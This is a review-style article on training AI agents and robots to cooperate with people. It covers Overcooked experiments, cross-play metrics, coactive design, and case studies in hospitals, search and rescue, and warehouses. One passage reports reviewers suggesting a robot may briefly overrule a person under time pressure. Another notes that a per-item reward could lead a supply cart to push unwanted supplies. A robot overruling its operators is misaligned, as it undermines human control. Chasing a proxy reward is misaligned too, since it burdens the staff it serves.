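# Learning to Cooperate with Humans in Social and Physical Tasks

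## What it takes to cooperate with a person

Human–agent cooperation is a field of artificial intelligence and robotics that studies how people and machines can carry out a task together. The machine may be a robot arm that passes parts to a fitter, or a program that controls the second character in a video game. A human–agent team consists of at least one person and one artificial agent working on a shared task. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies with human participants, distinguishes such teams from people using a tool, because an agent chooses its own next action.

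An agent can play well with copies of itself and still cooperate poorly with people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) paired people with agents in a simulated cooking game. The agents had learned the game by playing with their own copies, and they scored very well with those partners. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents had come to use only the top one, while people used both. When a person started to fill the bottom pot, the agent stood idle, waiting for that person to deliver a soup from the top one. In a second kitchen, shaped like a ring, the agents usually kept to one direction of travel and kept bumping into people who came the other way, until the person gave in. These observations of play with people are informal.

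### Why skill at the task is not enough

An agent that plans around a perfect partner is vulnerable to ordinary human mistakes, whereas an opponent's mistakes in a competitive game only help it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees. In the competitive game, the agent plays safe, expecting 3 points, and gets 7 because the person blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for a joint payoff of 8, assuming the person will play the best reply. The person doesn't, and both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

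Chess offers a cleaner test because programs can measure skill in it very exactly. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used a variant called hand and brain, in which a strong player names the type of piece to move and a weak partner picks the move. The weak partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. In ordinary chess, one of the paper's agents won only about 0.5% of the points against the top engine, Leela, but it won about 60% when each had Maia as its partner. Weakness alone did not explain the result, because Maia did not beat Leela when it took the strong player's seat. No people took part, so the experiment establishes only that a less skilled agent can be more compatible with a weak partner.

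Broader evidence from people comes from a different kind of work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on people who work with generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Where the experiments also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The studies vary a great deal, few of them measured the AI alone, and AI agents did most of the screening and data extraction, with small human audits. Still, the results show that adding a capable agent to a capable person doesn't guarantee a team that beats its stronger member.

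### The cooperative game, in words and in symbols

Most research on training such agents starts from the same mathematical model. An agent has a *policy*, a rule (usually a neural network) that determines its next action from what it has observed. Its *partner* is the person or program that takes the other actions. At each time step, the world is in some *state*, the agent and its partner act at once, the world moves to a new state, and both receive the same number, the *shared reward*.

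Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, write this two-player cooperative Markov game as ⟨S, A, T, R⟩:

- S is the set of states.
- A = A₁ × A₂ is the set of joint actions, one from each player.
- T: S × A₁ × A₂ → S is the transition function, which gives the next state. In games with chance it gives probabilities over next states.
- R: S × A₁ × A₂ → ℝ is the reward. The game is cooperative because R₁ = R₂ = R.

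"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the two actions. If player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows π₂, the team's expected score, called its return, is

J(π₁, π₂) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sᵗ, a₁ᵗ, a₂ᵗ) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The superscript is the time step on s and a, but an exponent on γ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 20 at step 100 counts as about 7.3. When players see only part of the state, each player's policy depends on that player's history of observations and actions instead, and the model is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

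Nearly all the difficulty comes from J having two arguments, π₁ and π₂. An engineer chooses π₁, but a human partner brings π₂, which nobody has written down.

### Self-play, conventions and cross-play

In the simplest case, two partners each choose A or B without talking. They score 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise.

The usual way to train an agent for such a game is *self-play*, in which the partner is a copy of the agent. Training settles on A or B depending on its random starting point, and the finished pair scores 1 either way. The pair has learned a *convention*, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if both partners follow it.

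In *cross-play*, many agents are trained separately and then paired up. If each is equally likely to have settled on A or B, two of them match with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.5. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) give an equivalent example in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, where robots swerve left or right to avoid each other. Robots that never crash with their training partners crash half the time with strangers.

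If people choose A 80% of the time, an agent that always chooses A scores 0.8 with them, while one that always chooses B scores 0.2. Both agents scored a perfect 1 in self-play, so their training scores can't be used to tell which is the better partner for people.

For two trained pairs π and ρ, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the cross-play score as

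XP(π, ρ) = ½ [ J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂) ],

which averages over who takes which seat. The average self-play score minus the average cross-play score is the gap that researchers report. In the example it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In practice the "separate" agents nearly always come from one program run with different random seeds, which looks like a soft test. Wolski and colleagues varied the code itself across 11 versions and found almost no difference, 4.89 within a version against 4.85 across versions, though for one training method in one game.

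The aim of *zero-shot coordination* is to work well with a partner never met in training, without practising together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a strict form of the problem, in which independent designers may agree on a learning method but not on the policies it produces. Its experiments used Hanabi, a card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints from a limited supply. Agents from one self-play method scored 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. They had developed private codes in training, so one agent would hint at a colour to mean "discard your first card" and its new partner would take the hint as "play your second".

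As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose other-play, which shuffles the colours between partners during training so that a code tied to one colour no longer works. Other-play raised the cross-play score of that method to 15.32. It also seemed to help with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

The second of those agents had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so a high cross-play score does not ensure a good score with people. In the two-option game, if some quirk of training pushed every run to B, the cross-play score would be a perfect 1 and the score with people would still be 0.2. Researchers use cross-play because it is easy to run, and a method that fails it is unlikely to work with strangers of any kind. But passing it is much weaker evidence that a method will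 work with people.

People often coordinate through things outside the rules, as Treutlein and colleagues note, such as a famous meeting place in New York or the side of the road on which everyone already drives. Strict zero-shot coordination deliberately ignores such labels, which limits what it can achieve. If a method cannot tell A from B, no policy can guarantee more than 0.5 in the two-option game, so the designer has to know something about people to reach 0.8.

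### Overcooked, the field's test kitchen

Most of the experiments use Carroll and colleagues' simplified research version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two cooks move on a grid of floor tiles, counters, pots and dispensers. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving hatch. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and a test game lasts 400 steps. A player has six actions: four moves, standing still, and "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves depending on the tile in front.

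The difficulty lies in the floor plan. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents by self-play on each of the five standard layouts and then swapped the partners:

| Layout | What makes it hard | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Two cooks collide in a tiny space | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different job | 278 | 278 |
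| Coordination Ring | Both must travel round the same narrow loop | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a dish alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round | 163 | 59 |

Gessler and colleagues argue that most of the loss in the last three rows happens because the agent breaks down when a new partner's slightly different movements lead to a kitchen arrangement it never saw in training. They attribute less of the loss to clashes of convention like A against B. When people left plates on several counters in the Cramped Room, agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion.

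To test this, they started training games from positions collected in mixed pairings. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it could not learn another agent's convention. Cross-play scores rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination. This is strong evidence for their view, but it does not fully support the claim that the gap nearly vanishes, because 71 points of it remained in Coordination Ring. Other versions of the game may differ. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) used a variant with several vegetables and chopping, and found that many joint plans had similar returns and that coordination did depend on conventions.

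Where one cook could do everything, the score also doesn't show when a hard-working person is making up for an idle agent.

Overcooked leaves out most of what makes real teamwork hard. The cooks have no bodies, so they can't drop a dish or get hurt in a collision. Both players see the whole kitchen and nothing happens by chance, so they have little need to talk, and the standard game gives them no language to do it in. A lost soup means 20 fewer points, whereas a mistake on a hospital ward may kill a patient. The cooks also have no employer, shift changes or chain of command. Newer versions address some of these gaps. OvercookedV2 adds hidden information and chance, and *DuoCook* (2026) moves the kitchen into three dimensions, although in *DuoCook* one model controls both cooks, the game engine does the walking, and the clock stops while the model computes. Results from Overcooked are therefore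 good evidence about coordination within the game, but they only suggest hypotheses about other settings.

### Physical and social demands

Outside the game, it helps to distinguish physical demands from social ones. The physical demands concern shared space, timing and objects, such as who goes through the doorway first, when to let go of a tool, and where to leave a part so that the other can reach it. The game's kitchen has a crude version of these demands. In the Cramped Room, some self-play agents always carried soup right and then down, even when a person was standing in the way and going down and then right would have worked as well.

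The social demands concern norms, roles, trust and the number of people involved. Wang and colleagues found that studies of human–agent teams focus far more on roles and shared mental models (team members' matching understanding of the task and of who will do what) than on how a team forms or improves over the long run. Trust depends on more than accuracy. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) builds on earlier findings that people trust an AI adviser largely according to whether it agrees with them, especially where they already feel sure. It combined specialised models, each less accurate than a standard one, and raised the accuracy of the human–AI team by up to 9%. Adding a second person changes the problem again, so *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tested its agents both with one person and with two.

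Many situations make physical and social demands at once. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car in a close convoy, which has to keep the right distances but also read a police officer's wave and know the local rules of giving way. The paper presents cooperation as a research problem in its own right, centred on four capabilities: understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and laws. *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2020) contains a similar list.

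The agenda is much wider than the cooperative Markov game. It includes situations with mixed motives, such as a driver who lets another into the lane only in return for a promise to keep moving. When players share a single reward, neither gains by breaking a promise, so commitment hardly matters and the remaining problems are mostly understanding and communication. That simplification fits a person and a robot who want the same shelf stacked, but it fits a hospital less well, because staff treating the same patient may have different priorities.

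### The order of the work

The builder of an agent for a real team first has to find out what the team's members need from one another. The agent then needs partners to train with. Because people are slow and expensive, the builder can instead learn a model of them from recorded play or simulate a varied set of partners. The agent must work out what a particular person is trying to do, adjust as that person changes, and learn the local norms. It also needs a way to communicate, for which builders increasingly use language models, and some sense of when to keep quiet. If it has a body, it must share a room with people safely. Once the agent can do all this, the builder can measure whether it cooperates with people, first in games and simulators, then in staged exercises, and finally at work.

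## What teams need in hospitals, search and rescue, and warehouses

Before training an agent, a builder can work out on paper what the members of a team need from one another. The builder lists the activities the person and the agent will share, marks who could do each one, and notes where one must wait for the other or rely on the other's work. The builder then turns this analysis into testable requirements. Some of the needs researchers report for hospitals, search and rescue, and warehouses are based on measurements, but many are based on the judgement of designers and the staff they consulted.

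### Who depends on whom

In 2014, Matthew Johnson and colleagues published a method for this analysis called coactive design. It centres on *interdependence*, where one team member's action makes another member's later action possible. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) explains that the analysis helps designers decide which parts of a task the person and the AI each do, and how the two signal to each other.

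*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) outlines the method as a loop. Designers identify the requirements, the alternative ways of doing each job and the dependencies between team members. They choose which dependencies to support and build that support. Then they evaluate the change using performance measurements and feedback from people, and start again. Team IHMC designed its operator interface this way for the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest for robots. A later analysis credits the method for the team's success, but with only one team, the method's effect can't be separated from the skill of the people who used it.

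For each dependency, designers ask whether the partners can observe, predict and direct each other. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) defines these terms. *Observability* covers the state of the task, the surroundings and the partner itself. *Predictability* means that each partner can foresee the other's actions well enough to rely on them. *Directability* applies to both partners, so a robot may redirect a person and a person may redirect a robot. The survey also criticises the method for neglecting robustness and security.

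Designers then chart the dependencies. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) does this for a humanoid robot and its operator approaching and opening a door. Arrows show the dependencies, and colours show how well each component works: green if it generally works, yellow if it sometimes fails, orange if it fails so often that whatever depends on it suffers, and red if it is missing or never works. Any dependency that isn't green is a candidate for improvement.

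*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) rates each team member both as a possible performer of a job and as a possible supporter, because a teammate who can't do a job may still make it quicker or more reliable. It also turns the colours into scores from 3 (green) to 0 (red) and adds them up for each member. The total can mislead, because a member can score high overall despite a red on the most important activity.

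Biswas and colleagues put interdependence in a form that a program can check. Every action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true. Player j's action at time t₀ and player i's action k steps later form an interdependence when

add(aⱼ at t₀) ⊆ pre(aᵢ at t₀ + k),

so that what the first action makes true is among the things the second one needs. In Overcooked, one cook passes an onion and the other can then pick it up. Two cooks could pass the same onion back and forth all game, though, and satisfy this definition while cooking nothing. Biswas and colleagues therefore count an interdependence as constructive only if the object ends in a state that belongs to the goal and doesn't come back unchanged to a player who already had it.

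The builder also has to know whether cooperation is *required*, because neither partner can finish the task alone, or *optional*, because one of them can. A poor agent stops the work altogether when cooperation is required. When it is optional, the builder has to show that the team does better than the person working alone.

In *Humanoids in Hospitals*, Atar, Liang and colleagues (2025) had people without clinical training remotely control a humanoid robot through seven simulated medical procedures in a laboratory. One was ventilation with a mask and a squeezable bag, where each breath should deliver 400 to 600 millilitres of air. When the robot held the mask with one hand and squeezed the bag with the other, 86.7% of breaths fell in that range, although it struggled to keep the mask sealed. When a person held the mask and the robot squeezed with both hands, 93.3% did. Cooperation was optional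 here, and its measured benefit was only one breath out of the 15 in each test. Three people working without the robot achieved 93%, 53% and 80%.

The other case was intubation, which means passing a breathing tube into the windpipe. Holding the mouth open takes an estimated 44 newtons, more than the robot could exert, so a person had to help pull on the instrument. A stronger robot might not have needed help. Whether cooperation is required therefore depends on the robot as well as the task, so the builder has to repeat the analysis when the robot changes.

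### From dependencies to requirements

A dependency chart shows a builder where to look, but the builder can still easily overlook whole kinds of need. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist. The group, from NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester, started with 72 candidate documents and kept 14, including standards from NASA, the US aviation regulator and the International Organization for Standardization. Two researchers independently extracted the requirements, initially agreeing on 87%, and ended with 361. The group sorted these into six categories and 21 subcategories.

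| Category | Requirements in first set (361) | Requirements in second set (448) | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | 56 | 70 | The robot tells the operator when it changes mode during a safety-critical operation |
| Control and coordination | 59 | 62 | The system indicates whether the person or the machine should perform an operation at a given moment |
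| Communication and decision support | 100 | 131 | A decision aid tells the operator when a problem is beyond its ability |
| Safety and risk mitigation | 61 | 60 | The robot stops, takes evasive action or asks the operator to take over when it passes its safety threshold |
| Team performance monitoring | 9 | 21 | The robot monitors the actions and performance of its human teammates |
| Team capabilities and authority | 76 | 104 | The automation gives most help when the user's workload is highest |

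Information sharing keeps the operator informed, for example by showing a battery reading on a screen. Advice to turn back because the battery won't last counts as decision support, since it is meant to change what the operator does. The five experts who reviewed the taxonomy (two academics, two engineers from large robotics companies and one person from a space agency) found the distinction useful, but pointed out that background information can become urgent as circumstances change.

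To test the taxonomy, the researchers collected 448 further requirements from 19 other sources in six fields. They placed 412 (92%) in existing subcategories. The other 36 fitted a category but no subcategory. Most of these concerned how a robot presents itself socially and keeps people engaged, and the rest concerned the robot's own performance or the conditions for explaining and accepting it. The test is good evidence that the list covers what engineers write down, but much weaker evidence about what teams need, because a requirement's count reflects how often authors thought of it and the sources were in English and mostly Western.

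Requirements differ considerably between fields. Of 75 healthcare requirements, 32 concerned communication and decision support, and only one concerned safety. In emergency response, only 3 of 61 concerned communication, while 30 concerned capabilities and authority. Defence documents emphasised control and coordination most. In manufacturing, safety came first with 43 of 145 requirements, including 39 on the layout and safeguards of the shared workspace, followed by communication with 40. The counts across all six fields add up to the expected 448, but the totals printed for each field sum to 482. Warehouses were not among the six fields, and manufacturing is the nearest match.

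Mavridou and colleagues also marked who leads in each subcategory. The robot alone leads in seven, including reporting its own state, explaining its recommendations and entering a safe mode. The person alone leads in four, such as configuring the robot and restarting it after an emergency stop. The remaining ten are mixed. When something fails, the robot usually detects the fault, the person chooses the response, and both carry it out.

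The reviewers objected to the assumption that control flows mainly from person to robot. Under time pressure, they argued, a robot may have to guide a person or briefly overrule one. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that people must keep the final decision, which Wang and colleagues restate for healthcare and aviation. A builder can write down who decides in each activity and what happens if that person doesn't respond, but can't settle the disagreement in general.

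The taxonomy has the fewest requirements for situations where something goes wrong. Of the 448 later requirements, one dealt with recovery from failure, three with starting or restarting the system, four with overriding it or shutting it down, and none with informing users of a decision aid's limits. The first set had 29 such requirements among 361, so formal standards cover these situations better. Neither set has much about monitoring people, which all five experts considered essential and difficult. It is harder for a robot to measure whether someone has understood than how fast they are moving.

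### Hospitals

Emergency department staff face very ill patients, heavy workloads, long queues and tasks that keep changing. *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (Bai, Han et al., 2026) describes these pressures and the chores that take staff away from patients, such as excess paperwork, avoidable walking and repeated communication. Much of this work needs no medical training, so it is an obvious place to start using robots.

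Some hospitals already use robots. TUG transports items between departments, Moxi brings medical supplies to nurses, and Gary does housekeeping. In long-term care, Lio entertains patients and handles routine jobs, while PARO offers companionship. Most of these jobs are peripheral to treatment, so a late delivery is a nuisance rather than an emergency. Atar and colleagues' humanoid works much closer to direct patient care, but a person controlled it and it worked on manikins, so we can infer little from it about what an autonomous robot could do on a ward.

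A robot that doesn't fit how a team already works can add to the workload it was meant to reduce, for example by interrupting nurses with questions or requiring staff to sign for deliveries. Routine tasks may also have a second purpose. Bai and colleagues note that a care worker helping a patient shower also talks to the patient and can spot skin changes that indicate a health problem. If a robot took over the shower, it would have to replace that check, or someone would have to notice that it was no longer being done.

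To find such needs, Bai and colleagues ran workshops for three hours a week over 14 weeks with 22 participants, including healthcare workers, programmers and artists. Teams designed robots for an emergency department, a rehabilitation facility and a sleep clinic, starting with storyboards, then building cardboard models and full-scale prototypes. With a full-scale model, teams can discover that a robot blocks a doorway or makes people uncomfortable, which they usually can't learn from a sketch. The method is well suited to discovering needs that engineers would miss, but it doesn't measure how often each need arises or whether a robot that meets it would help patients.

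Accountability also depends more on judgement than on measurement. Wang and colleagues argue that agents should stay under human supervision and pass complex or ambiguous decisions to experts. In an emergency room, this requires specifying who supervises the agent, because several staff may give instructions at once and the person in charge may change during a case.

### A supply cart in the emergency room

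Suppose a hospital wants a robot cart that brings supplies to the bedside. The cart can drive itself and open its drawers, but it has no arms. A first analysis might look like this. The ratings are assumptions for this example and would need to be corrected by observing real shifts.

| Joint activity | Cart | Nurse | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what the patient needs | Red: has no clinical authority | Green | The cart can't set off until someone asks |
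| Bring supplies to the bay | Yellow: people and beds block its route | Green, but has to leave the patient | People may have to make way for the cart |
| Open the right drawer | Green | Green | The nurse can reach it only if the cart parks well |
| Take out and use the item | Red: has no arms | Green | The item has to be in the drawer |
| Record what was used | Yellow: may miscount returned items | Yellow: may forget under pressure | Each can catch the other's errors |
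| Clear the bay | Yellow: may find no way out | Green if the wheels roll freely | A stretcher can't pass until the cart moves |

The nurse and the cart each depend on what the other does. The nurse's request establishes that bay 3 needs an airway kit, which is a precondition for the cart's delivery. The delivery puts the kit within reach, which the nurse needs before taking it. If the nurse puts the kit back unopened, the exchange would not be constructive under Biswas and colleagues' definition. Rewarding the cart for every item handed over would reward this exchange too, and might lead the cart to push unwanted supplies.

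On a quiet shift, cooperation with a delivery cart is optional because the nurse can walk to the storeroom instead. The cart is useful only if it saves staff more time than they spend guiding or moving it. During a resuscitation, nobody can leave the patient, so cooperation is required in practice and the cart has to be dependable. A small design choice can also create a new dependency. If the brakes lock when the battery dies, the nurse cannot push the cart out of the way and has to wait for a technician.

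The builder can now write requirements that someone could test:

- Within three seconds of a request, the cart displays the item, the bay and its arrival time on a screen that staff can read from the bedside.
- In each bay the cart parks in the same marked spot, unless a staff member directs it elsewhere.
- Any staff member can cancel a delivery or send the cart away with one touch, without logging in.
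- If the cart can't arrive within 30 seconds of its stated time, it alerts the person who asked, early enough for someone else to fetch the item.
- With the power off, one person can push the cart clear of the bay. After an emergency stop it moves only when a staff member restarts it.
- The cart never selects a drug or a dose, and it records who requested each item.

The times are placeholders. The builder could replace them by timing how long staff now take to fetch each item and asking clinicians how long a patient can wait for it. A staged exercise with a manikin could then compare teams with and without the cart on how long it takes to get a requested item, how often anyone leaves the bedside, and how often the cart interrupts someone.

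This list includes nothing about monitoring the team, which is one of the taxonomy's six categories. The cart might need to notice when nobody has responded to its alert. It probably shouldn't track each nurse's speed. Bai and colleagues point out that patients can feel watched by monitoring technology even when staff value it for safety, so the builder would have to discuss this concern with patients and staff before adding a camera.

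### Search and rescue

A robot team searching a collapsed building may have one operator, no reliable map and a radio link that fails underground. Designers commonly assume that the operator is critical to success, which would mean that cooperation is required. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams et al., 2022) tested how much the operator contributes, using 16 missions that lasted ten hours in total.

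The missions followed the rules of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots search unknown tunnels, caves and underground structures for objects such as ropes, backpacks and mannequins that represent survivors. A team scores a point for identifying an object correctly and reporting its location to within five metres. Four of the 16 missions were hour-long cave runs from an earlier event. Operators steered the robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total during those runs, which suggested that the robots might manage without operators.

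The other twelve were controlled half-hour runs at a test site in Brisbane, usually with three ground robots. The two operators were experts who had each done about 100 earlier runs. In six runs, the operator could steer the robots, set their destinations or mark areas to search first. In the other six, the operator launched the robots and then could not intervene. Each course held 16 objects.

| Measure over six runs each | With an operator's direction | Without it |
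|---|---|---|
| Objects found, of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average delay before the operator reviewed a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Safety-related stops | 2 | 3 |

(The mission records add up to 79 objects for the undirected robots. The total of 81 appears to include two that came in after time ran out.)

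Most of the difference in objects comes from one pair of runs, in which the directed team found 14 and the undirected robots found 7. An added obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the undirected robots got stuck in one area until time ran out. In the matching run, the operator got the robots through. On the same course with the other operator, the undirected robots found at least as many objects as the directed team. The operators in this experiment therefore helped mainly by rescuing the occasional run that went badly. Six pairs of runs with two operators are too few to estimate how often such runs occur, or to draw any conclusion from a difference of one safety stop.

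"Full autonomy" also needs qualifying. The robots' detectors produced many false alarms, so even in the undirected runs a person had to confirm each detection before it counted. The researchers also placed the radio relays in advance, because the robots could not decide where to drop them. In a real collapse, placing relays is part of the operator's job, but the experiment removed that task from both conditions. These were staged exercises with real robots, and they largely did not test how teams cope with lost communications.

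Operators rated directing the robots as more mentally and physically demanding than watching them, and they took longer to review what the robots had found when directing. Some of that delay may reflect the order of the runs, since each operator directed a team first and then watched the robots search the same course. It could also be that a person who is steering robots has less time to read their reports. Earlier research that Robinson and colleagues cite suggests that one person can handle four to eight partly autonomous robots, but often only one when controlling it directly in a complex task.

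After watching the undirected runs, the operators trusted the robots more and expected to intervene less. They also said they could not always understand the robots' choices, even when the results were good. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators lost confidence in the robots, took over and rolled them, damaging the hardware. An operator who has learned to leave the robots alone still has to notice the rare run in which they are stuck, so the robots need to show when they have stopped making progress. This need follows from the measurements, and 7 of the 61 emergency-response requirements in the NASA and Manchester collection concern keeping the robot's state visible to the operator.

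Novices seem to benefit from the same division of work. *I call shotgun!* evaluated a search robot with more than 100 untrained users, who did best when the robot drove and they concentrated on the search, directing the robot only occasionally. The finding is more credible because it held for both experts with several robots and beginners with one.

Other proposed needs in this field are still untested. Maben, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*, built a simulator in which one operator supervises a drone and a ground robot. In their example, the operator spots a survivor and, to save time, steers the ground robot around debris without calling the drone. The simulator logs what the operator looks at, decides and does, so that a future drone could infer that speed matters and offer help accordingly. The example makes it plausible that a drone needs to know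 the operator's priorities, but no study with operators has yet tested whether this knowledge would help.

### Warehouses

Order picking, or collecting items from shelves to fill customers' orders, accounts for up to 55% of a warehouse's operating costs and up to 60% of its labour, according to earlier work cited in *Dynamic AGV Task Allocation in Intelligent Warehouses* (Dehghan, Cevik and Bodur, 2023). In most small and medium-sized warehouses, people walk to the shelves. The work often leads to back pain and other musculoskeletal problems. People tire from walking with a load, but they are good at grasping objects of different shapes, which is difficult for robots.

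A common solution is for a robot to meet the picker at the shelf, take the item and carry it away. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (Keith and La, 2024) lists robots sold for this work, with payloads from 36 kilograms to more than a tonne, and fleet software that can coordinate up to 100 of them. Amazon's Kiva robots are the best-known example of the wider trend towards robots that reduce walking. Other machines, such as Magazino's TORU, can take some items off the shelf themselves. A robot that can only carry needs a person to pick, but cooperation is optional for any order that a picking robot could fill alone. Dehghan and colleagues model this optional case, where the main problem is deciding which orders go to people and which to robots.

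Robots that can carry items but not pick them have to wait at the shelf until a picker loads them, and a waiting robot can block a narrow aisle. Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *CARVS*, studied this in a simulation with 50 people and up to 100 robots. The planning program isn't given the pickers' locations, since most warehouses don't track them. It has one second to find routes that avoid collisions between robots, and if it fails, every robot stands still for that second.

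CARVS makes three changes to the rule of sending each robot to its nearest task. It sends an empty robot to a random first task, which stops robots from crowding around the packing area. It checks whether each robot can still reach its goal past the waiting robots, and if not, sends it to a spot where it won't cut off an aisle. If two robots on their way to collect items block each other, it lets them swap tasks.

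On a map of a real warehouse with 100 robots, CARVS missed about 91% fewer of its one-second deadlines than the nearest-task rule. On a larger map, also of a real warehouse, checking for blocked goals and swapping tasks together at least doubled the number of completed tasks, and the random first task raised it by at least another tenth. Several older planners, designed for warehouses without people, completed almost no tasks there. Li and colleagues also prove that the method eventually finishes every task if the map is connected and has at least as many junctions as robots, and if every wait for a person ends, but they don't prove how long that takes.

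The original task records were easy for every version of CARVS, so the researchers repeated each task ten times in the simulation to reveal differences between the methods. The result therefore applies to a warehouse far busier than the ones that supplied the maps, and is little evidence of how much those warehouses would gain at their current workload.

The simulated people are also simpler than real pickers. Each loading or unloading takes exactly ten seconds, nobody tires, and people never block a robot's path. The simulation can show that waiting robots cause congestion under these rules and that better planning reduces it, but not whether pickers could sustain the work. A robot that removes the walk between shelves may also remove the only break between lifts, so a warehouse could fill more orders while its pickers strain their backs more often.

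The number of pickers creates a similar trade-off. With too few, robots sit idle and block aisles, and with too many, people stand waiting. Li and colleagues expect warehouses to keep people fully occupied, which usually means having fewer people than robots. Being fully occupied is also a risk for pickers, so a needs analysis should include a limit on the pace that robots set, a way for a picker to pause the next arrival, and a record of lifts per hour alongside the number of orders filled. Measurements of pickers at work are needed to determine the pace at which these precautions become necessary.

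### The domains compared

| | Emergency department | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical team | Several staff with shifting tasks, and a robot that runs errands | One operator and several robots | Many pickers and a fleet of robots |
| Scarcest resource | Staff attention at the bedside | Operator attention and radio contact | Aisle space and pickers' stamina |
| Central dependency | The robot needs a clear request, and staff need the item within reach | Robots need help at obstacles, and the operator needs reports worth reading | The robot can't leave until a picker loads it, and other robots can't pass until it leaves |
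| Is cooperation required? | Usually optional for deliveries, but required when nobody can leave the patient | Often optional for exploring, but required for confirming finds | Required if robots only carry, optional if they also pick |
| Who should lead | Clinicians decide, and the robot reports and fetches | Robots explore, and the operator sets priorities and frees stuck robots | Software assigns and routes, and pickers need control over the pace |
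| Needs with measurements behind them | A second person's strength for intubation with one robot, on a manikin | Occasional direction and human checking of finds, in staged exercises with two operators | Relief from walking and strain, from studies of manual picking; less congestion, in simulation only |
| Needs that rest mainly on judgement | Few interruptions, clear accountability, fit with shifting roles | Recovery from lost communications, inference of the operator's priorities | Limits on pace, pauses, the right ratio of people to robots |

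## Learning a model of the partner from human data

To learn to meet a team's needs, an agent has to practise with a partner, but practising with people takes too long. Carroll and colleagues trained their cooking agents for millions of game steps in each kitchen but recorded only about 18,000 steps of human play per kitchen. A common solution is to build a *human proxy*, a model that imitates the recorded play, for the agent to practise with.

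### From recordings to a trained agent

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record people doing the task together, saving the state and both people's actions at each step.
2. Fit a model that predicts a person's action from the state.
3. Freeze the model, put it in the partner's seat, and train the agent to earn as much reward as it can with that partner.
4. Test the agent with a separate model, fitted to recordings held back from training, and then with real people.

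The usual way to fit the model is *behaviour cloning*, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. Training adjusts the model to minimise the cross-entropy loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π̂_θ(aₙ | sₙ), summed over n = 1, …, N.

N is the number of recorded steps, sₙ is the state at step n, and aₙ is the action the person took there. θ denotes the neural network's adjustable weights, and π̂_θ(aₙ | sₙ) is the probability the model assigns to the person's action, with the hat marking an estimate. A step adds 0.22 to the sum if the model assigned that action a probability of 80%, but 4.6 if it assigned 1%, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

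The agent's policy is then the *best response* to the finished model π̂_H:

BR(π̂_H) = arg max over π of J(π, π̂_H).

J is the team's expected return, as before, π is any policy the agent could adopt, and "arg max" picks the policy with the highest return. Because the model no longer changes, the agent can treat its choices as part of how the kitchen behaves and learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) point out in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that in complex games this finds only an approximate best response.

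The formula uses the model π̂_H, but the builder cares about the real person, π_H. In the two-option game, where people choose A 80% of the time, suppose an unlucky sample produces a model that chooses B 60% of the time. The best response to this model is to choose B every time, which scores 0.6 in training but 0.2 with people.

### The 2019 cooking experiment

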